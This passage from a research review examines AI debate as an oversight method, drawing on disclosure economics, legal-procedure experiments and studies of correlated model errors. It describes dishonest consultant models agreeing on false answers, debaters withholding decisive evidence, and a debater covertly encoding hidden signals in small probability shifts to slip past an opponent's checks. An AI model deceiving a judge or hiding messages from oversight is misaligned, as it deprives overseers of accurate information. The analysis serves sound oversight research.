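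Agents that agree on the most likely answer may still differ in how sure they are of it, and a judge who sees only the answer cannot tell. One possible safeguard is to record each agent's probabilities as well. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models ended up unanimously wrong on 23.9 per cent of the questions on which they had first disagreed. The researchers had each agent give a probability for every option, averaged these probabilities, and used questions with known answers to set how improbable an option had to be to be ruled out. If more than one option remained, a person would decide. This would have sent 81.9 per cent of the unanimous errors to a person, and simpler cut-offs on the average probability caught about as many.

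Disagreement resolution also assumes that consultants follow instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a dishonest model would cause similar trouble in a standard debate, but that may understate the difference. A debater facing a persuasive liar has to keep objecting, so the judge at least hears the objection, though a weak judge may not know how to evaluate it. A consultant can give in and end the exchange, and two dishonest consultants could agree on a false answer immediately. This is a serious limitation for a protocol meant to oversee models that people don't fully trust.

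### Consultants with different facts

The consultants in these experiments saw the same questions and had no private facts, so one can only infer how well the protocol would work on a hidden profile. The most likely problem is that the consultants would agree too soon. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of finding the right answer from its own facts, the most that the HiddenBench filter allowed, and otherwise chooses the decoy. If their answers are independent, both choose the decoy 64 per cent of the time, both are right 4 per cent of the time, and they have a dispute for the protocol to resolve only 32 per cent of the time. When the consultants agreed at the start, they would be wrong 94 per cent of the time, and the judge would have no sign that anything was missing.

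If the consultants did disagree, the search for a crux might bring out some private facts but not others. A partner who knows the river is high can contradict a consultant who recommends crossing the bridge to West City. But the protocol derives the crux from the arguments the consultants have already written, so the crux can't include a fact that neither has mentioned. In the A/B example, the unshared merits of A add to A's total but don't contradict anything a supporter of B would say, so two honest consultants could list every conflict between their arguments without mentioning those merits.

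## Which facts opposed debaters have reason to reveal

In the A/B example, a debater assigned to argue for A has a reason to mention every merit of A it knows, including those nobody disputes, which two consultants who only have to settle their differences lack. Economists and legal scholars have studied when people with a stake in a decision disclose what they know, and their results help predict which private facts opposed debaters will reveal.

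### One interested speaker

A listener can sometimes learn the whole truth from a single biased speaker. Easterbrook (1996), in *Adversary Inferences*, imagines a car dealer who truthfully tells a customer that a car gets at least 35 miles to the gallon. A naive customer takes this to mean about 40 and assumes the car is also safe in a crash. A sceptical customer reasons that the dealer would have said 36 if that were true, so the figure must be exactly 35. This customer also infers from the dealer's silence about the bumpers that they are the minimum the law requires.

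Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this. In his model, a seller has several pieces of data about a product and can report, conceal or vaguely describe them, but can't misreport them. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more they buy. If each side understands the other's motives and responds sensibly, the seller reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

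The seller can always disclose everything, so they will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate of the product at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands how sellers behave can't overestimate products on average. Since the estimate is never too low and is right on average, it must be right every time.

The process behind this result is often called unravelling. Suppose the evidence for a debater's answer is worth between one and five points, with each value equally likely, and the judge at first treats silence as worth the average, three. Debaters with four or five points then gain by disclosing their evidence. Only debaters with one, two or three points stay silent, so the judge should lower the value of silence to two. A debater with three points now gains by disclosing, which lowers the value of silence to 1.5, and a debater with two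 points then discloses as well. Only a debater with the worst possible evidence has no reason to disclose it, so the judge can infer that a silent debater's evidence is worth one point.

Easterbrook lists five conditions for learning the truth from a speaker who has a stake in the listener's decision. False statements must be detectable and penalized. The listener must know which outcome the speaker favors, which facts matter and which subjects the speaker knows about. The listener must also be able to decide correctly if given all the facts. Easterbrook, a judge, thinks none of the five conditions holds in American courts.

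An AI debate can meet the first two better than a court can, since software can check quotations and the judge knows which answer each debater has to defend. The other three are harder to meet, because people propose debate for judges who may not know which facts matter or how to weigh them, and in a hidden profile the judge doesn't know which facts each debater has. Milgrom's result depends heavily on knowing what the other side has, since it assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

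Length limits also keep some facts hidden. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled, but never finds out how bad the remaining facts are. A debater with a strict word limit is in much the same position as this seller, even if the judge is perfectly sceptical.

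### A speaker who may not know

Unravelling stops early if the speaker might have nothing to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller who tests a product but occasionally gets an inconclusive result. A seller who knows the product is poor can stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive.

On the five-point scale, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the debater found no evidence, in which case the judge's best estimate is the average, three. Debaters with one or two points now stay silent, and the judge should value silence at about 2.6. A debater with the worst evidence therefore gets credit for more than twice what it has. If the chance of finding nothing is only 10 per cent, a debater with two points reveals its evidence, and the judge should value silence at about 1.7. The judge learns something from silence in both cases, but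 how much depends on how likely the debater was to have evidence.

*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) applied this idea to disputes in which an arbitrator decides how much compensation a defendant should pay a plaintiff. Both parties can prove whatever they submit, but neither can prove how much they know, so the unravelling argument fails. Shin found that the arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple decision rule.

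An arbitrator can learn something even when neither party produces evidence. Suppose each party is equally likely to be in the right, and a document exists that proves which one is. The plaintiff finds it 80 per cent of the time and the defendant 20 per cent, and each produces it only if it helps their case. If nobody produces it, the arbitrator should favour the defendant, because the plaintiff would probably have found the document and shown it if it were helpful. An arbitrator who rules for the defendant whenever both are silent is right in 90 per cent of all cases. An arbitrator who searches without the parties' help, finds the document half the time and guesses the rest of the time is right in only 75 per cent.

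Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* reached a similar conclusion in a formal model. Hearing the two parties was strictly better than investigating alone, even for an arbitrator who was on average as well informed as they were. In the example with the document, however, the advantage comes entirely from knowing which party was more likely to find it. If both find it half the time, an arbitrator is right in 75 per cent of cases whether hearing them or investigating alone. The judge in an AI debate would therefore need to know something about each debater's access to evidence as well as which side it is on.

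### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information only under certain conditions, although many people assume it does so generally. Competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons well about the speakers' motives and is well informed about the issues and what the speakers want, as in the car example, but it is not generally enough if the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

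Milgrom and Roberts showed that when the speakers' interests are directly opposed, the judge doesn't need to know as much in advance or interpret their statements as shrewdly. Suppose two debaters both know everything and the judge takes their statements at face value. If the judge is heading for the wrong answer, one debater stands to gain by correcting the mistake and has the facts to do it. The judge doesn't have to notice that the other debater has left anything out. This makes debate especially attractive for weak judges.

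The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize Milgrom and Roberts's condition: all the facts come out if, whatever the truth is, some speaker wants it known. That speaker must also have the evidence, but in a hidden profile, the speaker who has it may want to hide it.

This is one reason Easterbrook thinks a second advocate is a poor substitute for a sophisticated listener. A defence lawyer can point out what the prosecutor left out, but neither side fully knows what the other knows, so neither can be sure what to look for. The judge also can't tell whether an advocate is withholding a fact or has never heard of it.

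Mistakes in human debates and consultancies fit this account. Michael and colleagues traced 52 per cent of the errors in their human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. A debater who tried this would face an opponent who had read the same story and could quote the missing passage. Judges also needed less evidence in debates, where they saw 61 per cent as much quoted text as in consultancies. But an opponent can still overlook a fact in the story, as the honest side often did in the debates that judges got wrong.

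Adding more speakers doesn't necessarily bring out more evidence either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when speakers lose something by disclosing information, they can reveal less if they expect others to reveal more, and the listener may end up worse off. When speakers lose something by concealing information, one speaker's openness can encourage the others to be open too. Debaters with a tight word limit seem closer to the first case, because every fact they state takes space from another argument.

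### Two debaters with half the facts each

In the A/B example, all twelve unshared facts favour A. If each debater holds six of them, only A's advocate has a reason to reveal its six, so the judge sees a tie.

Suppose the judge starts with the shared facts, which put A six points behind B. Each unshared fact that comes out improves A's position by one point, so if *u* of them come out, A's lead is

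*u* − 6.

Six facts bring the lead only to zero, even though neither debater has lied and between them they knew everything.

If the judge takes the debaters at face value, the verdict depends entirely on what A's advocate happens to know. Suppose each of the twelve facts goes to one of the two debaters at random, with equal probability. A's advocate then gets at least seven facts, enough to win, in about 39 per cent of debates, exactly six in 23 per cent, and fewer than six in the remaining 39 per cent. If the judge tosses a coin after a tie, the right answer wins exactly half the time, as it would if the judge tossed a coin without hearing the debate.

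In a debate between opponents, a fact comes up reliably if a debater who knows it would gain from revealing it, recognises its value and has room to state it. Having more people know the fact helps only if they would gain from it, whereas in a friendly discussion each additional person who knows it gives it another chance to come up.

Different rules change the result as follows:

| Conditions | Unshared facts stated | A's lead as the judge sees it |
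|---|---|---|
| Each debater knows six, and the judge takes them at face value | 6 | 0 |
| Both debaters know all twelve | 12 | +6 |
| Each knows six, and the judge correctly interprets silence | 6 | +6 |
| Each knows six, and B's advocate truthfully answers a question about one of its facts | 7 | +1 |
| Each knows six, and B's advocate must truthfully list everything it knows | 12 | +6 |

When both debaters know everything, the improvement comes entirely from A's advocate. The result would be the same if B's advocate knew nothing. A length limit could remove the improvement, because the judge would be back at a tie if A's advocate had room for only six facts.

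The judge can also infer the right answer from silence, but only if the judge knows that each debater holds six private facts and that each fact helps one side or the other by one point. B's advocate would have stated any fact that helped B, so if that advocate says nothing, the judge can count all six facts in A's favor without learning what they are.

If the judge knows only that the debaters may have private facts, the inference is much weaker. B's advocate might be hiding six facts or have none. A's advocate has stated six but might be hiding others. A judge who suspects both of hiding equally damaging evidence still sees a tie. A judge who always takes silence as a sign of hidden damaging evidence will penalize debaters who had nothing to reveal.

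Making debaters answer truthfully helps if someone asks the right question. "What do you know that helps the other side?" would bring out all six hidden facts. A question about one defect of B brings out at most one, and A's advocate may not know which defects to ask about. One useful answer is enough to break the tie here. If A's advocate had started with only four of the unshared facts, it would need three to put A ahead.

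In practice, nobody can guarantee truthful answers, and questioning can also make an honest party look dishonest. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modelled a dispute in which a party can present suggestive evidence while hiding decisive evidence. The opponent's questions sometimes expose the concealment and sometimes wrongly discredit a party that hid nothing. They found that if both sides have gathered the same evidence, cross-examination with no chance to repair the damage shifts some errors from one side to the other but leaves the overall error rate unchanged.

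Suppose, to simplify, that 70 of 100 parties have disclosed everything and deserve to win, while the other 30 are hiding a decisive fact and deserve to lose. A judge who believes all of them makes 30 mistakes. The opponent then asks questions that all 30 dishonest parties and 30 of the honest ones fail. A party that fails is as likely to be honest as dishonest, and the judge rules against it. This corrects the original 30 mistakes but creates 30 new ones. The opponent has no reason to ask fairer questions, because it gains whenever the other party fails.

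Fluet and Lanzi found that the error rate falls if the questioned party's own lawyer can then ask further questions, or if the court does some of the questioning. This helps more honest parties than dishonest ones. However, parties who expect a hostile cross-examination still have less reason to gather evidence in the first place. Fluet and Lanzi's model is a reason to let AI debaters explain their answers before the judge decides. Michael and colleagues' protocol partly allowed this, since judges could question the debaters between rounds and the debaters could respond.

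### Facts that help neither debater

Debaters with opposed interests have reason to reveal only facts that help one of the assigned answers. In the evacuation scenario, suppose one debater must argue for West City and the other for East Town, when the villagers should go to North Hill. The West City debater gains from mentioning the fire in the tunnel, and the East Town debater gains from mentioning the high river and the dam. If each debater knows the facts that damage the other's answer, together they may rule out both towns, and a judge who is free to reject both answers could choose North Hill. But the judge hears none of these facts if each debater knows only the ones that damage its own answer.

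Now suppose both debaters know that rescuers have cleared a safe path to North Hill. Neither is arguing for North Hill, so the fact hurts both their answers and neither has a reason to mention it. Giving them complete information wouldn't help. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition fails because neither debater wants the truth known.

Experiments usually avoid this problem by assigning the correct answer to one of the debaters. Someone who uses debate on an open question can't do that, because they don't know the answer. Irving and colleagues' original game let the debaters choose their own answers, so a debater who recognises the case for North Hill can gain by arguing for it. But in a hidden profile, both debaters may choose the decoy, and then neither gains by revealing the facts against it.

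Other facts don't affect the verdict, so debaters are free to mention or omit them for their own reasons. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with many different sets of true claims. It can choose among these sets, and frame and order the claims, to influence what the judge believes about something else. A correct verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge has received a fair picture of the evidence.

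They demonstrate this in a theoretical protocol where one debater reports a probability for each step of a long calculation and an opponent can challenge reports that are too inaccurate. Small errors don't change who wins, so a debater can shift its reports slightly to send information about an unrelated yes-or-no question. Each report carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent deviations over several rounds, which would limit this particular strategy. Rewarding debaters only for winning leaves room both for this kind of hidden signaling and for the danger in a hidden profile, where information never reaches the transcript.

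### Experiments on legal procedure

Researchers tested some of these ideas on people long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a case about whether a man acted in self-defence when he stabbed a friend who had knocked him to the floor. The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge.

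Some students had to advance one party's interests, and their pay depended partly on winning. The others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. The researchers also varied what the students believed about the other attorney's role, and whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts they found favoured their side.

The partisan students searched harder than the neutral students only when the evidence was against them. When a quarter of the facts were favourable, the partisans bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. The difference was not significant when half or three-quarters were favourable. This is mildly encouraging for hidden profiles, where the shared facts count against the right answer. The debater defending that answer starts with an apparently weak case and so has the most reason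 to keep looking.

The partisan students were about as selective in passing on facts as the theory predicts. Lind and colleagues scored selectivity from 0, for passing on the same mix of facts a student had found, to 1, for the most one-sided selection possible. Partisan students averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, while neutral students stayed below 0.15. Partisans passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues suggest that the competition may have made them so eager to win that they mistook some of these facts for helpful ones.

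They then matched students into pairs to see what a judge would have received from both attorneys together:

| Facts for and against the first party, as found | Passed on by two neutral attorneys | Passed on by a partisan for the first party and a neutral attorney | Passed on by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | about 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

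When two partisans faced each other, they made a lopsided case look closer than it was, mostly because the one with the weaker case bought more facts. That partisan bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about seven were favourable, while the one with the stronger case bought 17, of which about 13 were favourable. If each passed on only the favourable ones, about 35 per cent of the facts would support the weaker case, close to the 36 per cent that Lind and colleagues observed. They point out that this can correct for an unrepresentative set of findings, but it understates the stronger case if the findings were representative.

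The judge received an average of 18 to 20 distinct facts in every condition, with no reliable difference between types of procedure. The partisans suppressed almost everything that hurt them, but their opponents were searching the same pool of facts and could supply what they left out. The experiment is therefore good evidence about advocates who have access to the same material, but much weaker evidence about facts that only one side could find. It didn't measure whether the verdicts were accurate.

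Counting facts also ignores how strong they are. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled two kinds of court. The adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the inquisitorial court gathers a sample of evidence itself and takes the average. They found that neither is always better, since the parties know more but an ideal inquisitor is neutral. Suppose five pieces of evidence are worth 1, 2, 2, 3 and −5 points to one party. The average favours that party by 0.6, but if each side presents only its best piece, the judge compares 3 with 5 and rules for the other party. A short debate could favour an answer with one striking argument over one with several modest arguments.

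*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) reports the experiment most relevant to hidden profiles. It measured how often hidden facts came out and how accurate the decisions were. The judge-controlled procedure did better when information was private, while the party-controlled procedure did better when the parties' information was correlated. This fits the A/B example well. An advocate who has some idea of what the other side knows can expose what it is hiding, but a judge may have to go looking for a fully private fact.

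Judges could make up for some of this by drawing the right conclusions from silence, but people don't seem to do so reliably. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at cases in which the decisive facts never came out. The people deciding them did not reason as Shin's theory predicted, and those in adversarial proceedings were more inclined than those in inquisitorial ones to split the money at stake equally. A judge with that inclination would probably accept the tie in the A/B example, even if the silence of B's advocate were good evidence for A.

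## Debaters who know the same things, and facts that count only together

Most debate experiments use two copies of one model and give both the same text, so neither debater has a private fact to reveal. Irving and colleagues noted that giving both agents the same weights is an easy way to make them equally capable. Debate between such copies can still help a judge in other ways.

### What two copies can still add

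Two copies of the same model can tell the judge things it doesn't know, for instance by quoting a story the judge hasn't read. They can also search more widely than one copy, because a model doesn't find everything it could in a single attempt. Du and colleagues' copies, for example, first gave different answers to the same problem purely by chance. A copy that criticises an answer may also notice a mistake it could have made itself, since checking is often easier than solving. For example, one failing input shows that a program is wrong.

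Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge on programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. In three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, adding a critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the debate made no difference. So debate can help without any private facts if the critic notices something the judge would miss.

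Two copies of a model can't supply a fact that neither knows, and they will often overlook a mistake that both would make. Assigning them opposite answers forces one to object, but that copy has to base its objection on the same knowledge.

### The value of what only one debater knows

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for what debate gains when the debaters know different things. Young compares debate with a single model that learns from AI feedback on its own answers. The ideal answer can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, and a model's knowledge as the set of directions in which it can move. The model's score is the length of the arrow's shadow on those directions. Two models together cover more directions, so the shadow can be longer, but knowledge they share adds nothing.

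Let *K* be the better model's score alone and η (eta) the value of what only the other model knows. The new knowledge is at right angles to what the better model already covers, so Pythagoras' theorem gives a combined score of √(*K*² + η²). The gain from debate is

√(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

For a model that scores 0.6 alone, the gain depends on η as follows:

| Value of the other model's private knowledge (η) | Combined score | Gain from debate |
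|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

If both models know the same things, η is zero and debate adds nothing. With a little private knowledge, η is small and debate adds very little, roughly η²/(2*K*), so halving η cuts the gain to about a quarter. When η is much larger than *K*, the gain is close to η.

This last result seems to contradict Elasky and colleagues, whose critics helped without knowing anything the proposer didn't. The results differ because Young assumes that each model already finds the best answer its knowledge allows and that the judge scores every answer perfectly. Search and criticism are useful only where one of those assumptions fails. The formula therefore measures the benefit of pooling knowledge, but not the benefit debate's supporters usually have in mind, which is helping a judge who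 can't score the answers unaided.

### Shared, one-sided and compositional knowledge

Young distinguishes three regimes. With shared knowledge, η is zero. With one-sided knowledge, only one model knows something useful that the other doesn't, and Young concludes that debate has an advantage. This doesn't follow from the formula, which compares debate with the better model alone. A model that holds all the useful private knowledge could reach the combined score by itself, so the gain would be zero. Young's example of this regime splits the useful knowledge between the models, which score about 0.71 each alone and 1 together. Debate could still be valuable when knowledge is one-sided, because the judge may not know which model is better informed, but the formula doesn't include this benefit.

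The third regime, compositional knowledge, covers facts that count only together. Young replaces the linear score with the smaller of two quantities, one that only the first model can supply and one that only the second can. Either model alone scores zero, however good its part is. The high river and the dam release in the evacuation task work in much the same way.

Young proves that a debate can reach an answer that neither model could reach alone. In the proof, the first model proposes an answer and the second adds the missing part. That looks more like collaboration than debate. An opponent who has to defend a different answer has no obvious reason to complete the first model's answer.

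### When the reward for winning gets in the way

Young examines this problem with a game in which each debater either shares its private knowledge or argues strategically for its own position. Suppose the joint answer scores 1 if both share, 0.6 if neither does, and 0.2 if only one does. Each debater receives the joint score, plus a bonus λ (lambda) if it argued strategically. Debater A moves first, and B sees A's choice.

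If A argues strategically, B always does the same, since sharing would leave B with only 0.2. If A shares, B compares 1 for sharing with 0.2 + λ for arguing strategically. A can work all this out in advance:

| Bonus λ | B's payoff if A shares: sharing, strategic | A's payoff: sharing, strategic | Score of the joint answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0, 0.4 | 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0, 0.7 | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.6 |
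| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1 | 0.2, 1.5 | 0.6 |

In the middle row, B would share if A did, but A earns more by not sharing. The threshold is the score when both share minus the score when neither does, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Above 0.4, the debaters stop combining what they know and lose the whole benefit of having different facts.

The threshold depends on the order of moves. If the debaters choose at the same time, as they did when writing arguments in Khan and colleagues' study, the bad outcome can persist even with no bonus. This is because a debater who expects the other to withhold gets 0.6 by withholding too and 0.2 by sharing.

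The game also differs considerably from a real debate. Both debaters can collect the bonus, whereas in a zero-sum debate only one can win, and neither earns anything for a good joint answer. Young also assumes that withholding a fact earns the bonus, although revealing one can help a debater win too. The game illustrates well how competition can keep debaters from combining facts, but its threshold is not a suitable basis for setting the reward in an actual protocol.

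More basically, the main formula assumes that debaters pool what they know. Young states, without deriving it, that at equilibrium a debate can reach any answer that the two models' combined knowledge supports. Hidden-profile findings cast doubt on this, since the groups in HiddenBench had all the necessary facts between them and still usually answered wrongly. Young does call the formula a ceiling, and later in the paper lets knowledge pass between the models round by round, but if one debater reveals nothing relevant, the other never catches up. The paper has no experiments, so it is also unclear what values η takes for real pairs of models.

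### How different current models are

Research on models' mistakes gives some indirect evidence about η. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than they would by chance. Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82 per cent of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. If they agree on 91 per cent, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

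A judge may also favour a debater that is similar to it and shares its misconceptions. One large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right (51 per cent against 41).

The models aren't identical, however, and even a weaker model can evidently know things that a stronger one doesn't. Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. They estimated that making full use of what only the weaker model knew would raise the largest possible gain from 11.2 to 14.1 percentage points.

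Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

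Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one.

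Lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean fewer shared mistakes, because accuracy matters as well. If two models accept a fraction *p* and a fraction *q* of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a fraction

*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept the same 9.8 per cent of false claims. Replacing one with a model from another family might reduce the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2 per cent. But if the replacement accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the shared errors fall only to 9.5 per cent.

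Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same in practice with 15 models, whose verdicts they read from the models' internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the two models still both accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, down from 9.8 per cent. With another method, pairing across families slightly raised that share, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

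*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) perhaps comes closest to measuring η. The best of 15 models answered 92.3 per cent of a mixed set of questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7 per cent. On a harder set, the figures were 85 and 97 per cent. So on 4 to 12 per cent of questions, the best model was wrong but another was right. Chen tried four ways of choosing which model to trust on each question of the mixed set, but they captured almost none of the possible gain. One of them, GPT-5-mini, picked the best overall model every time.

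Discussion doesn't reliably use these differences either. In *SLMJury* (2026), debates between small models with different architectures were less accurate than their strongest member alone. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that deliberation among judges improved accuracy in diverse panels and reduced it in homogeneous ones.

All these studies compare models that see the same question. In a hidden profile, the important differences come from what each participant has read, so an experimenter can create debaters with private knowledge by giving copies of one model different documents. The agents in a HiddenBench group, for example, were copies of the same model with different clues. Different training might still help if it leads one debater to see the importance of a fact that the other would overlook.

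### What the formal guarantees cover

Several theorems describe conditions under which honesty wins a debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with arguments that contain a flaw nobody can find. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but Bob can't find a factor and so can't say which claim is false.

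In their protocol, Bob only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she has the direction right, her reward is larger the further off his estimate is. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a human checks the last one. If neither debater can find the flaw, Bob can spread his doubt across all the claims, and Alice can't gain from it.

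The theorem, which the researchers corrected in July 2026, gives both debaters the same question and access to the same human judgement. The proof that a dishonest Alice can't do well uses a strategy for Bob that can consult Alice's own strategy at every step. Bob can therefore draw on whatever Alice knows, which he couldn't do if she had a document he had never seen. The proof that an honest Alice can win requires her to be able to answer every smaller question herself. This half of the theorem doesn't depend on what Bob knows, so it might extend to an honest debater who alone holds all the evidence, if the human can check it. It doesn't cover two debaters who each hold part of the evidence.

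*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question, whereas the earlier result held only on average. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and answers them. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of the smaller claims at random, with suitable probabilities, for further debate.

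Facts that count only together can raise an argument's sensitivity, which makes a lie harder to catch. Suppose a conclusion follows if most of 99 studies support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those 66 claims must be wrong, so a random check finds an error at least one time in four, and the sensitivity is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all 99 facts to be true, a single error can overturn it, and a random check may find that error only one time in 99, so the sensitivity is 99. The four clues in the evacuation task would be manageable, with a sensitivity of 4. But these odds multiply with each further level of argument. Over three levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64 with a sensitivity of 4, but could be as low as about 1 in 970,000 with a sensitivity of 99. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially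 better if it can use human judgement only for verdicts.

This protocol also gives both debaters the same question and the same access to human judgement. More importantly, it accepts a breakdown into smaller claims only if true answers to those claims guarantee the right conclusion. A hidden profile violates that condition. In the A/B example, an advocate for B can cite A's three shared defects and B's three shared merits. All six claims are true, so Bob could check every one without catching a lie, but the conclusion is false. The argument fails because it leaves out other facts, and a judge who doesn't know those facts can't tell that the list is incomplete.

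In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) consider a debate in which only one debater holds the evidence, and ask whether that evidence can stay secret. Their example is a company that wants to prove that a new drug molecule passes certain tests without revealing its structure. Anyone repeating a test has to submit the molecule, and so has to know what it is. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove that, in general, no debate can convince the judge while keeping such evidence from an opponent and a judge who both follow the rules. An exception is possible if a trusted party, such as the laboratory, signs its results. The debater with the evidence in this model is honest and wants to prove its claim, so the theorem doesn't show that debate gives a debater any reason to reveal evidence against its own answer.

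## What judges learn from debate when the source is hidden and when it is visible

The theorems about debate assume very capable debaters, but experimenters have mostly tested the simpler question of whether a judge picks the right answer more often after reading a debate. The results depend heavily on what else the judge can read. If only the debaters have seen the source, they can help just by passing on the right few sentences, whereas if the judge has the same material, they can help only by improving the judge's reasoning.

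### Readers short of time

In two early experiments, judges had the source but too little time to read it properly. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts that later researchers also used. Most of the texts were science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Writers who had read the text argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one in at most 500 characters, and chose up to three short excerpts as evidence. They earned a bonus each time a judge picked their answer.

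The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They saw either the story alone, the story with excerpts chosen by both sides, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and excerpts. Adding the arguments didn't help. So the writers helped judges by finding relevant passages, but not by explaining what the passages meant.

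The writers had worked separately, so neither side had answered the other. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, who were the better half of a larger pool, now had five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. For some questions, the scoring made it worth abstaining unless they were at least 75 per cent sure. These were the results after both rounds:

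| What judges saw | Weak incentive to abstain: right, wrong | Strong incentive to abstain: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Story and excerpts | 74.8%, 17.5% | 66.7%, 13.7% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 72.2%, 20.7% | 64.7%, 13.3% |

The arguments made no significant difference. But judges in the comparison group also saw the excerpts, which the writers had picked to help their side win, so those judges already had much of the evidence that a debate might bring out. Both experiments count against short written arguments, but they give little reason to reject using opposed advocates to find evidence.

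### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge. They recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team and let the judge decide when to stop. Judges chose correctly in 84 per cent of 154 debates, compared with 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy late in the project, when a somewhat different group was taking part.

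Judges needed little of the text. Debaters quoted 3.5 per cent of a story on average, or less than 1,000 of its roughly 28,000 characters. Consultants quoted 5.8 per cent, yet their judges did worse. The choice of passages evidently matters more than the amount quoted.

Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50 per cent at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so on average they would have scored higher in the consultancies by saying 50 per cent at the start and stopping.

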